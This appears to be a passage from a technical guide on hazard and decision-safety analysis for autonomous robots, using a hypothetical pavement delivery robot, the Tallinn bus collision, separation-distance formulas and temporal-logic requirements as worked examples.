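| Obstacles and simple objects | Things shaped like a point, a line or a surface, and things with volume, which may be fixed, movable or moving | A stone, a wire fence, a closed gate, a rolling bale |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, people | An automatic feeder, a second robot, a sheepdog, a walker |

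For each entry, the analyst records how the robot would normally interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what would follow, and what could prevent it. The survey comes before the traditional analysis of faults inside the robot and does not replace it.

Dogramadzi and colleagues sort obstacles by shape because every object looks to the robot's sensors like a point, a line, a surface or a volume, so no object can fall outside the scheme. They therefore call the classification logically complete, while conceding that their choice of categories is arbitrary. However, having a category for every object does not ensure that someone will think of every object that belongs in it, such as a wire fence under "line".

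Four participants in a workshop at Bristol in September 2011 were the first people outside the team to try the method. They spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They listed a floor with water or broken glass on it, where the robot could slip and fall over. It could also lose track of its position there, because it uses the turning of its wheels to estimate how far it has moved. They also listed a doorstep, where the robot might topple and hit someone. They proposed that the robot travel slowly and carry a sensor that detects irregularities in the floor.

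Spilled drinks and sharp fragments on the floor had also come up in the earlier sessions, but as results of the robot's own mistakes. The survey group treated the wet floor as something the robot might find on arrival, whoever had spilled the drink. This is a real improvement, because a café floor can be wet for many reasons unrelated to the robot.

The trial was small, though. The participants needed help from the method's inventors and did not consider the column for details of how an interaction fails. The trial also didn't compare groups using different methods for the same amount of time, so we can't separate the benefit of the survey from the benefit of having new people look at the problem. It does give some support to the idea that people find more hazards in a robot's surroundings when the form they use covers those surroundings.

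### Starting from the harm

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the analyst instead starts by listing the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. For the invented robot, a loss is a serious injury to anyone, and one such condition is that the robot is on the road when vehicles have right of way.

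The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The planner sends commands to the motors, and the sensors return data about the surroundings. Remote staff may be able to stop or move the robot. The diagram can also include people outside the company, such as drivers.

The analyst then takes each command in turn and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities to check. For the command "enter the crossing", they might produce:

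| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot stays at the kerb and blocks a wheelchair user who is trying to leave the road |
| Given when it should not be | The robot enters on red |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot enters in the last seconds of green |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot halts halfway across |

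The third row is easy to overlook because the robot enters on green. If the road is 10 m wide and the light changes after 5 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has covered only 7.5 m and is still in the path of traffic, even though it obeyed the signal.

Finally, the analyst looks for what might cause each unsafe command. The robot's belief state could be wrong, or a correct command could reach the motors too late. Either can happen without any part breaking, and finding such causes is the method's main advantage over FMEA. The method also works for mistakes that involve several people. On a building site, the diagram would include a foreman who sends someone to check a trench while an autonomous excavator is digging it. The excavator may be working correctly, but the foreman may have no way of knowing that its arm is about to swing.

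STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it cannot show that a robot meets a numerical target. The number of cases also grows quickly, because the analyst must check every command against all four possibilities in every relevant situation. Its most important limitation is that the result depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the diagram. If the diagram contains only the robot and its remote staff, nobody will analyse what a bus driver does. An environmental survey beforehand would help by listing the people and machines that might belong in the diagram.

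### Scenarios written by language models

All these methods take hours of expert time, and language models could save some of it. Given a description of the domain and the categories of the environmental survey, a model can write a thousand scenarios far faster than a committee could. Experts would still need about 83 hours to read them at five minutes each, and many of the scenarios would probably repeat each other or describe things that could never happen.

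The number of real hazards still missing is therefore a better measure of success than the number of scenarios. A team can estimate it roughly from two lists, using the same calculation ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose a human team finds 40 hazards and a model finds 30, and 20 of them are the same. The team found two thirds of the model's hazards. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, the total is 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are missing.

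The calculation only works if the two lists are independent and no hazard is much harder to find than the others. A language model has learned from text written by people, including published hazard analyses, so it may well miss the same hazards as the human team. The lists will then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of how many hazards are missing will be too low. Two teams of engineers from the same university would have the same problem.

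Accidents that happened after a model's training ended offer a better test. For example, a tester could describe delivery robots in Tallinn to a model whose training ended before 26 October 2026 and see whether its scenarios include passengers falling over in a bus. One success would prove little, but testing a few dozen such accidents would show much more if the tester also counted how many useless scenarios the experts had to read for each useful one. Until a model does well on such a test, it makes more sense to use its list to supplement the human team's list than to replace it.

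### The Tallinn accident

The robot in the Tallinn accident was working for the delivery company Bolt. At about 6 p.m. it entered the crossing at Luise and Tehnika streets on a red light. The bus driver braked, but the bus and the robot still collided. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that a camera on the bus recorded the impact and the robot being pushed across the road. According to Daily Baltic, the city's bus company, Tallinn Transport, told reporters that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. Even so, the braking threw standing passengers to the floor.

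Starship has added a little detail to its explanation since the first reports. According to *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the illuminated advertisement was behind the traffic light, and the signals lined up from the robot's position. If so, the software may have treated a light meant for vehicles as its own.

IT之家 also reports that Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the robot's light sensor did not work properly. This could mean that a component failed, a possibility FMEA should have found. It could also mean that a working sensor could not cope with the light, which fits the rest of the explanation better. IT之家 took the story from the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, and the wording may have changed in translation.

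Aaviksoo said, "There are many lessons to be learned, but exceptional situations do occur" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). But two of the three conditions, darkness and an illuminated advertisement, are ordinary in cities. Their combination with the alignment of the signals may have been rare, but it was a fixed feature of the junction, so any robot using that crossing at night could have met it. Someone who walked the route after dark with a camera at the robot's height might well have noticed it. Starship has since rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigates, which in effect removes the junction from their operating domain.

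What happened after the collision is disputed. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. Wilkins quotes an official of Tallinn Transport as saying, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The robot reportedly carried on with its delivery. Tallinn Transport pointed out that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting the legal obligations may be an offence.

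Starship denies that the robot fled. According to The Machine Record, the company says the robot's data show it at the roadside, out of the traffic, for some minutes after the collision. According to IT之家, the company says the robot waited at the scene for about ten minutes, then contacted the support team, and was off the road only after that. The two versions differ on where the robot waited, but either could be true even if the robot had gone by the time the police came. Andrei Novikov of Tallinn Transport's management board said the police would have to establish what happened.

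The dispute suggests adding the aftermath of a collision to the list of scenarios. A robot that stays in the road may cause a second accident, but one that drives off may leave injured people without help and remove evidence. Its makers need to decide beforehand where it should wait, whom it should contact and who may allow it to leave.

### Which method would have found the passengers?

A team using guidewords would very likely have found the wrong entry, since "reports green when the signal is red" follows directly from the list, but it could easily have misjudged the consequences. A 35 kg robot can do little damage to a city bus, so a team thinking about the collision might have written "robot destroyed" and rated the case as damage to property. FMEA has the same weakness, and an analyst using it might not even find the wrong entry if every component was working.

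The environmental survey would have done better. The robot will certainly meet buses in a city, and the form requires the analyst to write down how such a meeting could go wrong. The survey also covers ambient conditions, which should lead the analyst to consider darkness. It is less certain to identify the hazard from the advertisement, because an analyst could enter the advertisement as a flat obstacle and never consider that it also gives off light.

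STPA could have identified the danger to the passengers most directly, but only if the diagram included the bus driver as well as the robot and its operators. The driver's command is "brake". If the driver doesn't brake, the bus hits the robot at speed. If the driver brakes hard, people standing in the aisle may fall. Once the robot is close in front of the bus, the driver may have no safe option left, so the robot has to avoid creating that situation.

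The most reliable order is therefore to survey the surroundings first, add the drivers and other people from the survey to the STPA diagram, and use guidewords and FMEA for the robot's own functions and parts. Hindsight makes it easy to be confident about this, but some of the information was available long before the accident. In April 2020, a delivery robot in Tallinn struck the wheel of a turning bus, according to Daily Baltic. Nobody was hurt, but it showed that robots and buses could collide there. Hawkins and colleagues ask for reviewers with a range of experience, and a bus driver would have been a good choice, because bus drivers know what hard braking does to standing passengers.

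## Finding which decisions are dangerous

A robot's makers can learn from a list of hazards that a bus may be approaching a crossing, but not which of the robot's choices would endanger the people on board. In 2022, Osborne and colleagues found plenty of work on building and checking the decisions of autonomous machines, but it assumed that somebody already knew which behaviour was safe. They proposed a method for finding this out, called Decision Safety Analysis, and a version of it is now the core of stage 2 of SACE.

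### The five steps

The analyst starts with a flow chart of one of the robot's tasks, which marks the points where the robot needs information and the points where it has to choose. The steps are easiest to follow with one of Osborne and colleagues' examples, a driverless shuttle arriving at a British roundabout:

1. List the relevant features of the surroundings. A cyclist coming round from the right is relevant to the shuttle's decision. A pedestrian on the footpath 20 m behind it is not.
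2. Find the decision points and the options at each. The options can only involve what the shuttle controls, which is its speed and direction. It can enter the roundabout or stop and wait.
3. Combine each option with the true state of the surroundings and the robot's belief state. There may or may not be a cyclist, and the shuttle may or may not have detected one, so each option appears four times.
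4. Judge the outcome of each combination. The analyst writes down each harmful one as a task, a state of the surroundings and a decision: the shuttle is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is on it to the right, and the shuttle enters.
5. Define mitigations, such as another sensor or a new safety requirement. To find the causes of a dangerous decision, the analyst applies guidewords, as in HAZOP, but only to the points in the flow chart that could contribute to it.

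Step 3 produces some combinations that people might not think of. For example, if the shuttle's belief state contains a cyclist who isn't there, the shuttle may brake suddenly, and a vehicle behind could run into it.

A robot can make an unsafe decision even when its beliefs are correct, so *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) recommends two analyses. The first identifies errors in the robot's model of the world, and the second identifies decisions that would be undesirable even if the model were perfect.

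### A robot at a blind corner

Osborne and colleagues tried the method on small robots they were developing to carry packages around a three-storey university building. The building's management system opens doors and operates the lift for the robots. In one scenario, a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. A wall may block the robot's view permanently, or a bag left against a desk may block it temporarily.

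The robot has four options, and the analysis gives these outcomes:

| True state | Belief state | Continue at current speed | Continue more slowly | Take another route | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Corner | Collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Corner | No corner | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but based on a wrong belief | Safe but inefficient |
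| No corner | Corner | Safe, but reveals a planning fault | Safe, but reveals a planning fault | Safe, but reveals a planning fault | Possibly unsafe, because sudden |
| No corner | No corner | Correct | Safe, but reveals a planning fault | Not analysed | Not analysed |

Continuing at the current speed is correct in the bottom row but causes a collision in the top row. Stopping is safe when there is a corner but may be unsafe when there isn't one, perhaps because someone walking close behind would not expect it. A robot that has missed the corner but happens to take another route is safe only by luck.

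The table led to six requirements, and the belief column helps decide where each one belongs. If the robot has detected the corner and drives on regardless, its decisions need to change. Osborne and colleagues require it to consider blind corners when it plans a route, to slow to 0.25 m/s as it approaches one, and to give audible and visible warnings. These rules are useless if the robot hasn't detected the corner, so the building's management system must enforce lower speeds near permanent corners. The robot must detect temporary ones itself, for example by using a depth camera to notice that it can't see as far as usual. The sixth requirement is that the robot must not detect corners that don't exist.

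The speed of 0.25 m/s matters because the table rates merely slowing down as hazardous. The invented delivery robot needs 1.875 m to stop from its top speed but only about 0.16 m from 0.25 m/s, so at that speed it could stop for almost anything that came into view as it rounded the corner.

The requirement to detect every corner conflicts with the requirement to detect no false ones, since more sensitive detection usually produces more false alarms. To balance them, the makers need to know how bad each error would be. In the SACE version, analysts can add a severity to each outcome. For example, a car entering a roundabout may cause only minor injuries if it hits another car, but may kill a cyclist.

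The York table uses a single true-or-false entry for both the corner and the object. A robot will often have detected a blind corner without being able to see what is behind it, and the table has no row for that case. Treating the two facts separately would fix this, but each yes-or-no fact multiplies the number of combinations by four, because it can be true or false and the robot can believe either. With four options, one fact gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations and two facts give 4 × 4² = 64.

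Whether an outcome counts as safe also depends on the analyst's judgement. Osborne and colleagues call stopping in front of a real object "safe but inefficient". In a similar table for SACE, Hawkins and colleagues call it a possible obstruction hazard, which seems right for a corridor that people may need in a fire. The analyst leaves safe outcomes out of the guideword study, so an outcome wrongly called safe in step 4 may get no further review.

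### The invented robot at a signalled crossing

The invented robot is at the kerb, where it can go or wait. With one fact, the colour of the pedestrian signal, there are eight combinations:

| Signal | Belief state | Action | Outcome | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Go | Dangerous, despite a correct reading | 1 |
| Red | Red | Wait | Correct, unless the robot blocks the kerb | 4 |
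| Red | Green | Go | Dangerous, because of a wrong reading | 2 |
| Red | Green | Wait | Safe by luck, unless the robot blocks the kerb | 2, 4 |
| Green | Red | Go | Safe by luck | 1 |
| Green | Red | Wait | Inefficient, and dangerous if the robot blocks the kerb | 4 |
| Green | Green | Go | Correct if the road is clear and enough green time remains, otherwise dangerous | 3 |
| Green | Green | Wait | Inefficient, and dangerous if the robot blocks the kerb | 4 |

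The dangerous outcomes lead to four requirements:

1. The planner shall not command the robot to enter the crossing while its belief state is red.
2. The robot shall enter on a red signal that it has misread as green in fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings.
3. The robot shall enter on green only if no vehicle is too close and it can reach the far pavement before traffic has right of way.
4. While waiting, the robot shall leave enough room for people to get off the road.

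In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues treat the two ways of entering on red as a single hazardous scenario, because they count a belief as a possible cause of the scenario and not as part of it. The two causes still need separate requirements. The first requirement is a rule for the planner, which a tester can check by giving the software a red signal and seeing whether it ever commands an entry. But a planner that follows this rule perfectly will still send the robot into the road if the signal is red and the belief state is green, as apparently happened in Tallinn.

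The second requirement is much harder to meet. Suppose the signal is red at half of the robot's arrivals. The robot may then act on a misreading at no more than 1 in 50,000 red signals. If it waits for 30 seconds at each red signal and reads the signal ten times a second, it has 300 chances to make a mistake. If one false green is enough to start it moving, no more than about 1 in 15 million readings (300 × 50,000) may be wrong. This calculation lets misreadings use up the whole limit for wrong entries, so they must be even rarer if the robot ever enters wrongly for other reasons.

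The makers could require three green readings in a row. If errors were independent, each reading could be wrong about once in 250, and all three would be wrong together about once in 15.6 million. This would work well against flicker or a passing reflection, but it would do little about a misleading light that stays in place, because the robot would probably make the same mistake three times.

For that kind of error, the robot needs a different source of information. York's building slows robots near corners that they may not have detected. In the same way, a city could have its traffic signals transmit their colour by radio, and the robot would enter the crossing only if the radio and the camera agreed. The city would have to equip every crossing on the route. Until it did, the maker could keep the robot away from crossings where the lights are hard to read.

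The safe-by-luck rows are also worth recording during trials. Suppose pedestrians in front of the robot block it nine times out of ten when it misreads a red signal. A tester who counts only wrong entries will see one tenth of the misreadings. On an empty street at night, the same robot will enter on red ten times as often.

### Distances and later decisions

Recording a belief only as true or false leaves out how wrong it is. Suppose the invented robot is travelling at top speed and begins to react when its belief state places a person 2 m away, but the person is really 1 m away. The robot travels 0.75 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.25 m for braking, and it hits the person at about 1.3 m/s. In a true-or-false table, its belief would count as correct because it had detected a person who was really ahead. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the distance at which a robot must detect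 an object depends on the robot's size, speed and brakes, but they leave such figures for later work.

The method also considers one decision at a time. In the earlier example, the robot is 7.5 m into a 10 m crossing when the signal turns red. If it continues at 1.5 m/s, it will be off the road in 1.7 seconds. Stopping would take longer, 2 seconds, and leave it 9.4 m across, still in the road. An analyst who draws up a table only for the kerb, where waiting is the right response to red, will miss this, and a planner that always stops on red would make the situation worse. The robot needs a second table for the middle of the road, though the third requirement should mean that table is needed less often.

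### The evidence from York

Osborne and colleagues derived 32 safety requirements across all the package robots' tasks, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. Including requirements for the building is useful because a team that looks only at its own robot may overlook safety measures the building could provide.

To test the method's efficiency, they also did a full guideword study of every point in the flow charts. It ran to 834 lines and took a long time, but it produced no further requirements for the robots. This is decent evidence that analysts can skip the safe outcomes without losing much. It is weaker evidence that the 32 requirements were complete, because both analyses used the same building description and flow charts, and anything missing from those could be missing from both analyses.

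The people who invented the method also did the comparison, and they did not report how many hours either analysis took. They studied only one robot system, in a building they could largely control, and did not claim that the results would apply elsewhere. They planned to try the method outdoors, with several robots, and on decisions that follow one another or happen at the same time.

### Later uses

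There is still little evidence from outdoor settings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) adapts SACE for a hypothetical driverless light-rail system in Berlin that uses cameras to detect obstacles. It suggests checking the list of hazards by interviewing train drivers and reading old incident reports, and similar checks would be useful for a pavement robot. But the paper only outlines the steps and does not analyse any decisions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that organisations in several fields are using SACE, although that doesn't show how well the decision analysis works on a street.

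The most detailed later application is indoors. It is not fully independent, since two of its six authors came from York. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) analysed a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. Their paper is *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*. The box and its two robot arms were real, but the AI that would make the decisions was hypothetical. In one hazardous scenario, an arm carrying an object continues along its path even though its mounting frame is in the way. The collision could break the seal, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame.

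The method produced so many outcomes that the team had to rate their severity to separate the dangerous ones from the merely inconvenient. They also limited the analysis to four tasks, because analysing everything would have taken too long. They expect a safety case for the autonomous functions to roughly double the time a project spends on safety assurance, at least at first. This work was for a sealed box with controlled lighting and humidity, and a street has far more features to consider.

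The team also found no guidance in SACE on how to show that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. Hawkins and colleagues suggest simulation as another check, but Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that SACE gives little guidance on how to do it. In their system, one language model writes scenarios and a second criticises them. A simulator runs the scenarios, and the results determine what the first model writes next. They report that this finds more hazards than the methods they compared it with. It could be especially useful for dangers that a table with one or two facts would miss, such as an obstacle that is hazardous only when other obstacles are in particular places.

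Mulvana and colleagues also found that simple, predefined behaviour could easily replace many of the glovebox's autonomous decisions. It could easily replace some of the invented robot's decisions too. For example, the robot's makers could choose a waiting place at each crossing in advance, well clear of the kerb, so that the robot never has to decide where to wait.

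## Writing requirements that a robot can be held to

Decision analysis gives a team a list of hazardous scenarios. For the invented robot, one might be that it keeps its speed while driving along a pavement towards a person who is walking towards it. A tester cannot pass or fail a robot on this scenario until someone decides how close the person may get before the robot brakes, on what surface, and how often the robot may get it wrong.

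### The safe operating concept

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues divide the safe operating concept into three parts: the definition of "sufficiently safe", the safety requirements for the robot as a whole, and, if necessary, one or more reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits that apply under particular conditions. Requirements on individual components, such as "The brakes shall act within 0.1 s", come later because they depend on a design.

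For the wording, they recommend a standard pattern, "the robot shall" do something, with an opening word that shows when the requirement applies:

| Opening | Applies | Example for the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | The robot shall not exceed 1.5 m/s |
| When | After an event | When a person in its path comes within 6 m, the robot shall start braking within 0.5 s |
| While | During a state | While the pavement is wet, the robot shall not exceed 0.9 m/s |
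| If … then | After an unwanted event, such as a failure | If the camera delivers no image for 0.2 s, then the robot shall brake to a stop |
| Where | Only to robots with a certain feature | Where the robot has a radio link to the signals, it shall enter a crossing only if radio and camera both report green |

The openings can be combined, as in one of SACE's examples, where a moving robot has to sound a warning when a person is "present". Although the grammar is clear, "present" is ambiguous. If it means within 20 m, a robot on a shopping street will sound the warning almost constantly. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest a project dictionary that gives each such word one meaning.

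Their example of a reduced operating domain is a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed. The shuttle may continue to a safe place, but only at low speed. A team can also leave the operating conditions unchanged and remove one of the robot's abilities. If the hypothetical robot reads crossing signals poorly after dark, the company could restrict it to daytime, or let it work at night but have remote staff decide when it crosses.

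### The separation distance

The figures of 6 m and 0.9 m/s in the table come from a formula for factory robots. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes the protective separation distance, the shortest distance the standard permits between a person and any dangerous moving part of a robot. It is the sum of four things: how far the robot travels while reacting, how far it travels while braking, how far the person walks in the meantime, and margins for the sensors. For a robot with speed v, reaction time T and braking a, and a person walking at speed h, it is:

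S = vT + v²/(2a) + h(T + v/a) + margins

If the robot doesn't measure the person's speed, the standard value for h is 1.6 m/s. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the invented robot travels 0.75 m while reacting and 1.125 m while braking. Reacting takes 0.5 seconds and braking takes 1.5 seconds, and in those 2 seconds the person walks 3.2 m. The total is 5.1 m before margins, most of it from the person's walking.

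The margins depend on the sensors. Suppose the robot can misjudge a person's position by 0.3 m and lose track of them for 0.2 s. Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report*, allowed gaps of that length when they tested automated trucks, a baggage tractor and a forklift in Austria. The robot and the person approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so a gap adds another 0.62 m, and the total becomes 6.0 m.

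Each of these inputs is an assumption. The standard speeds, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm, don't cover running. Kivikangas and colleagues simulated a pedestrian at 10 km/h, or 2.8 m/s, which would raise the invented robot's distance to 7.4 m before margins. They also point out that a design aimed at absolute safety would treat every pedestrian as a child, and that many manufacturers decide against this. A manufacturer has to write down what it decides, because nobody can work that out from "6 m".

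It is also easy to copy the wrong formula. For a fixed machine behind a light curtain, the distance is the person's speed times the stopping time, plus a margin. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) warns that if the robot can also walk towards the curtain, its speed must be added to the person's. Even the right formula gives a wrong answer if one input is wrong. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a robot arm that moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 s, using a stopping distance of 0.05 m. An arm that slowed evenly would travel 0.25 m in that time, and using that distance nearly doubles the answer.

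The formula also works backwards. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the highest safe speed from the distance available. With C for the margins, the result is:

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − h

At a corner where the robot can detect people only 2 m away, this gives a speed limit of 0.51 m/s before margins and 0.24 m/s with the sensor margins used earlier. The second figure is close to the 0.25 m/s in York's blind-corner study. If someone could appear less than 0.8 m away, no speed is low enough, because a person walks that far before the brakes act.

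A wet surface that halves the robot's deceleration to 0.5 m/s² doubles the braking distance to 2.25 m. It also increases the stopping time from 2 seconds to 3.5, and the person walks 5.6 m in that time. The total distance before margins rises from 5.1 m to 8.6 m. If the sensors only reach 6 m, the robot has to slow to 0.94 m/s, which is the wet-weather limit in the table. This is a reduced operating domain, and it only works if the robot can detect that the pavement is wet. Otherwise the limit has to apply all the time.

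On a busy pavement, people constantly pass within a metre of the robot. If it had to keep the full separation distance from everyone, it would have to move slower than 0.1 m/s. The maker could instead rely on contact limits and require the robot either to keep the separation distance or to stay below 0.5 m/s. This is probably the only workable rule in a crowd, but it allows some contact.

### Dividing a requirement among the parts

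No single part of the robot can meet the 6 m requirement alone, so the team divides it. The reaction time of 0.5 s is a budget, and one way to spend it is:

| Part | Requirement | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Scan the path ahead to a distance of 6 m | 0.1 s |
| Understanding | Report a person's position to within 0.3 m, with no gap longer than 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Deciding | Command full braking if the person is closer than the separation distance for the current speed | 0.1 s |
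| Brakes | Start to act, and slow the robot by at least 1.0 m/s² on dry paving | 0.1 s |
| Infrastructure | Give a clear view of 6 m at corners on the route | None |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to enforce, since a delivery company can't order someone to trim a hedge. Until the view is clear, the robot's map has to mark the corner as a slow zone. Private sites have more options. Kivikangas and colleagues list roadside cameras that extend a vehicle's view, and they expect test sites to use infrastructure, access control or safety operators where a weakness in the vehicle is hard to fix in time.

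The allowed error rate must be divided too, among the possible causes of error. A limit of 1 wrong entry in 100,000 crossings equals 10 in a million. The maker might allow 6 of those for misread signals, 3 for missed vehicles and 1 for planner faults.

The division of requirements among the robot's parts may have to change when the team buys those parts. If the only affordable scanner is reliable to just 4 m, the robot can't meet the sensing requirement, even with better software. The team can buy a second sensor or lower the robot's top speed to 0.93 m/s, and either choice changes the requirements for other parts.

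Every part of a robot can also meet its requirement while the robot as a whole does not. Suppose the engineers who build the recognition software take "person" to mean someone standing or walking. The software passes all their tests, but the robot hits a man kneeling to tie his shoe. To catch such errors, Hawkins and colleagues want reviewers to check whether meeting the requirements for the parts would satisfy the requirement for the whole robot, rather than accept a bare statement that they are linked. They expect this check to be harder for autonomous systems than for traditional ones, because a short requirement for the robot can turn into a great deal of detail about its software.

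### Measuring the margin

A tester who has recorded a run needs a precise way to decide whether the robot kept a rule. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a notation for such rules. A rule starts with a comparison between a threshold and a quantity that has a value at every moment, such as a distance. The operator G ("always") requires the comparison to hold throughout a stated interval, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at some point in the interval.

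For the invented robot, the separation distance before margins simplifies to S(v) = v²/2 + 2.1v + 0.8. If d is the distance to a person in its path, the rule from the start of the run until the robot stops, at time T_stop, is:

G[0, T_stop] (d(t) − S(v(t)) ≥ 0)

The robustness of a run is the margin by which it keeps or breaks the rule. For an "always" rule it is the smallest margin at any moment in the run, and for an "eventually" rule it is the largest. If "and" joins two rules, the robustness is the smaller of their two values.

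Suppose a person 6.5 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s for two seconds and then stops. In one run the robot starts slowing at once, by 0.5 m/s every second. In another it does the same thing one second late. Each entry shows the actual distance minus the required distance, in metres:

| Time | Slows at once | Slows one second late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.50 − 5.08 = 1.42 | 6.50 − 5.08 = 1.42 |
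| 1 s | 4.25 − 3.40 = 0.85 | 4.00 − 5.08 = −1.08 |
| 2 s | 2.50 − 1.98 = 0.52 | 1.75 − 3.40 = −1.65 |
| 3 s | 2.25 − 0.80 = 1.45 (stopped) | 1.00 − 1.98 = −0.98 |
| 4 s | | 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05 (stopped) |

The first run has a robustness of 0.52 m and the second −1.65 m. The second robot still stopped 0.75 m short of the person, but that was lucky, because the person happened to stop walking. A tester who only counted collisions would have passed both runs.

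Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, also object that researchers testing robot arms usually report only how often the arm completes its task. Their software calculates robustness while a simulated robot works. One of their example rules limits a wrist motor's command to 12 newton metres. Runs that peak at 11.9 and at 6 both pass, but only the second leaves much room for a heavier object.

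Robustness has its own weaknesses. The robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins, but a margin of 0.5 m can't be compared with one of 20 N until the tester converts both to a common scale, such as a percentage of the limit. The smallest margin also doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalised 19 rules for self-driving cars. Scoring a car's clearance from other vehicles by the sum of its violations, instead of the worst one, changed which of two drives came out better in six cases. Checking only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, and not its whole body, changed the result in 69 cases.

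The distance must also come from equipment outside the robot. If the robot never detected the person, its log contains no distance to them and no violation. Kivikangas and colleagues similarly measured the final stopping distance by hand to check the sensors' calibration.

Language models can now translate plain sentences into temporal logic, and Tumova and colleagues cite work that guarantees the translation is correct. However, a correct translation preserves any flaws in the original requirement.

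### When requirements conflict

If the invented robot's camera fails halfway across a road, the robot cannot meet both the requirement to brake to a stop and the requirement to be off the road before traffic has right of way. A team can easily remove this conflict by limiting the first requirement to the pavement and adding a separate one for the road. The team should try that first, but it only works for conflicts that somebody has noticed.

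A maker can rank the rules that a robot must follow. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this that was used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds spent above the limit. The planner compares outcomes on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. It doesn't rule out any outcome completely, because the car still has to act when every option is bad.

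Suppose someone stumbles in front of the invented robot on a crossing, just before the signal changes. With the most important rule on the left, the options might score:

| Option | Energy of impact with a person | Time in the road after traffic may go | Distance outside the markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 39 J | 0 s | 0 m |
| Stop and wait | 0 J | 4 s | 0 m |
| Steer round | 0 J | 0 s | 0.5 m |

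The first column rules out driving on and the second rules out waiting, so the robot steers round the person and leaves the marked crossing. If the last two columns were swapped, it would wait in front of the traffic.

Traffic law already ranks some of its rules. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), people directing traffic in Britain override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. But when two rules that say "should" conflict, the paper's software leaves the choice to the car. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of engineers who want regulators to accept that safety sometimes overrides the law, as when a car crosses a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. In return, the engineers would require a transparent hierarchy showing when safety overrides the law.

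The main objection to ranking is that it can make a moral choice look like a technical setting. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that other people cause, so the car hits the object. That seems reasonable here, but the same strict ranking treats a scratch that is the car's fault as worse than a death that isn't. Similarly, if "never touch a pedestrian" came first for a delivery robot, it would stop in front of a bus, endangering its passengers, to avoid brushing someone's sleeve.

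I would not be fair to blame ranking alone for this.

The usual alternative is to add the scores together with weights, which hides the same choices in the weights. A town council can at least read and argue about a ranked list. Censi and colleagues say that the priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public discussion. For that to work, the public would need to see the ranking's results in particular cases, like the scratch and the death, as well as the names of the rules.

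Asking people doesn't produce a single ranking either. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human judgements of which of two drives was better, and it matched about 81% of them. The typical annotator agreed with the overall verdict only about 84% of the time, so no ranking was likely to match the judgements much more closely. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The ranking favoured a lane change to give them more space, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

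### Common faults

Many bad requirements contain a word that no tester can measure. One of SACE's examples requires a car to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. Hawkins and colleagues accept this wording only because engineers can calculate the distance from assumptions about braking and road friction, and must document and check those assumptions. Another example requires that the alarms on an insulin pump not "unnecessarily distract" nurses. To be testable, this requirement needs something like a maximum number of false alarms per shift.

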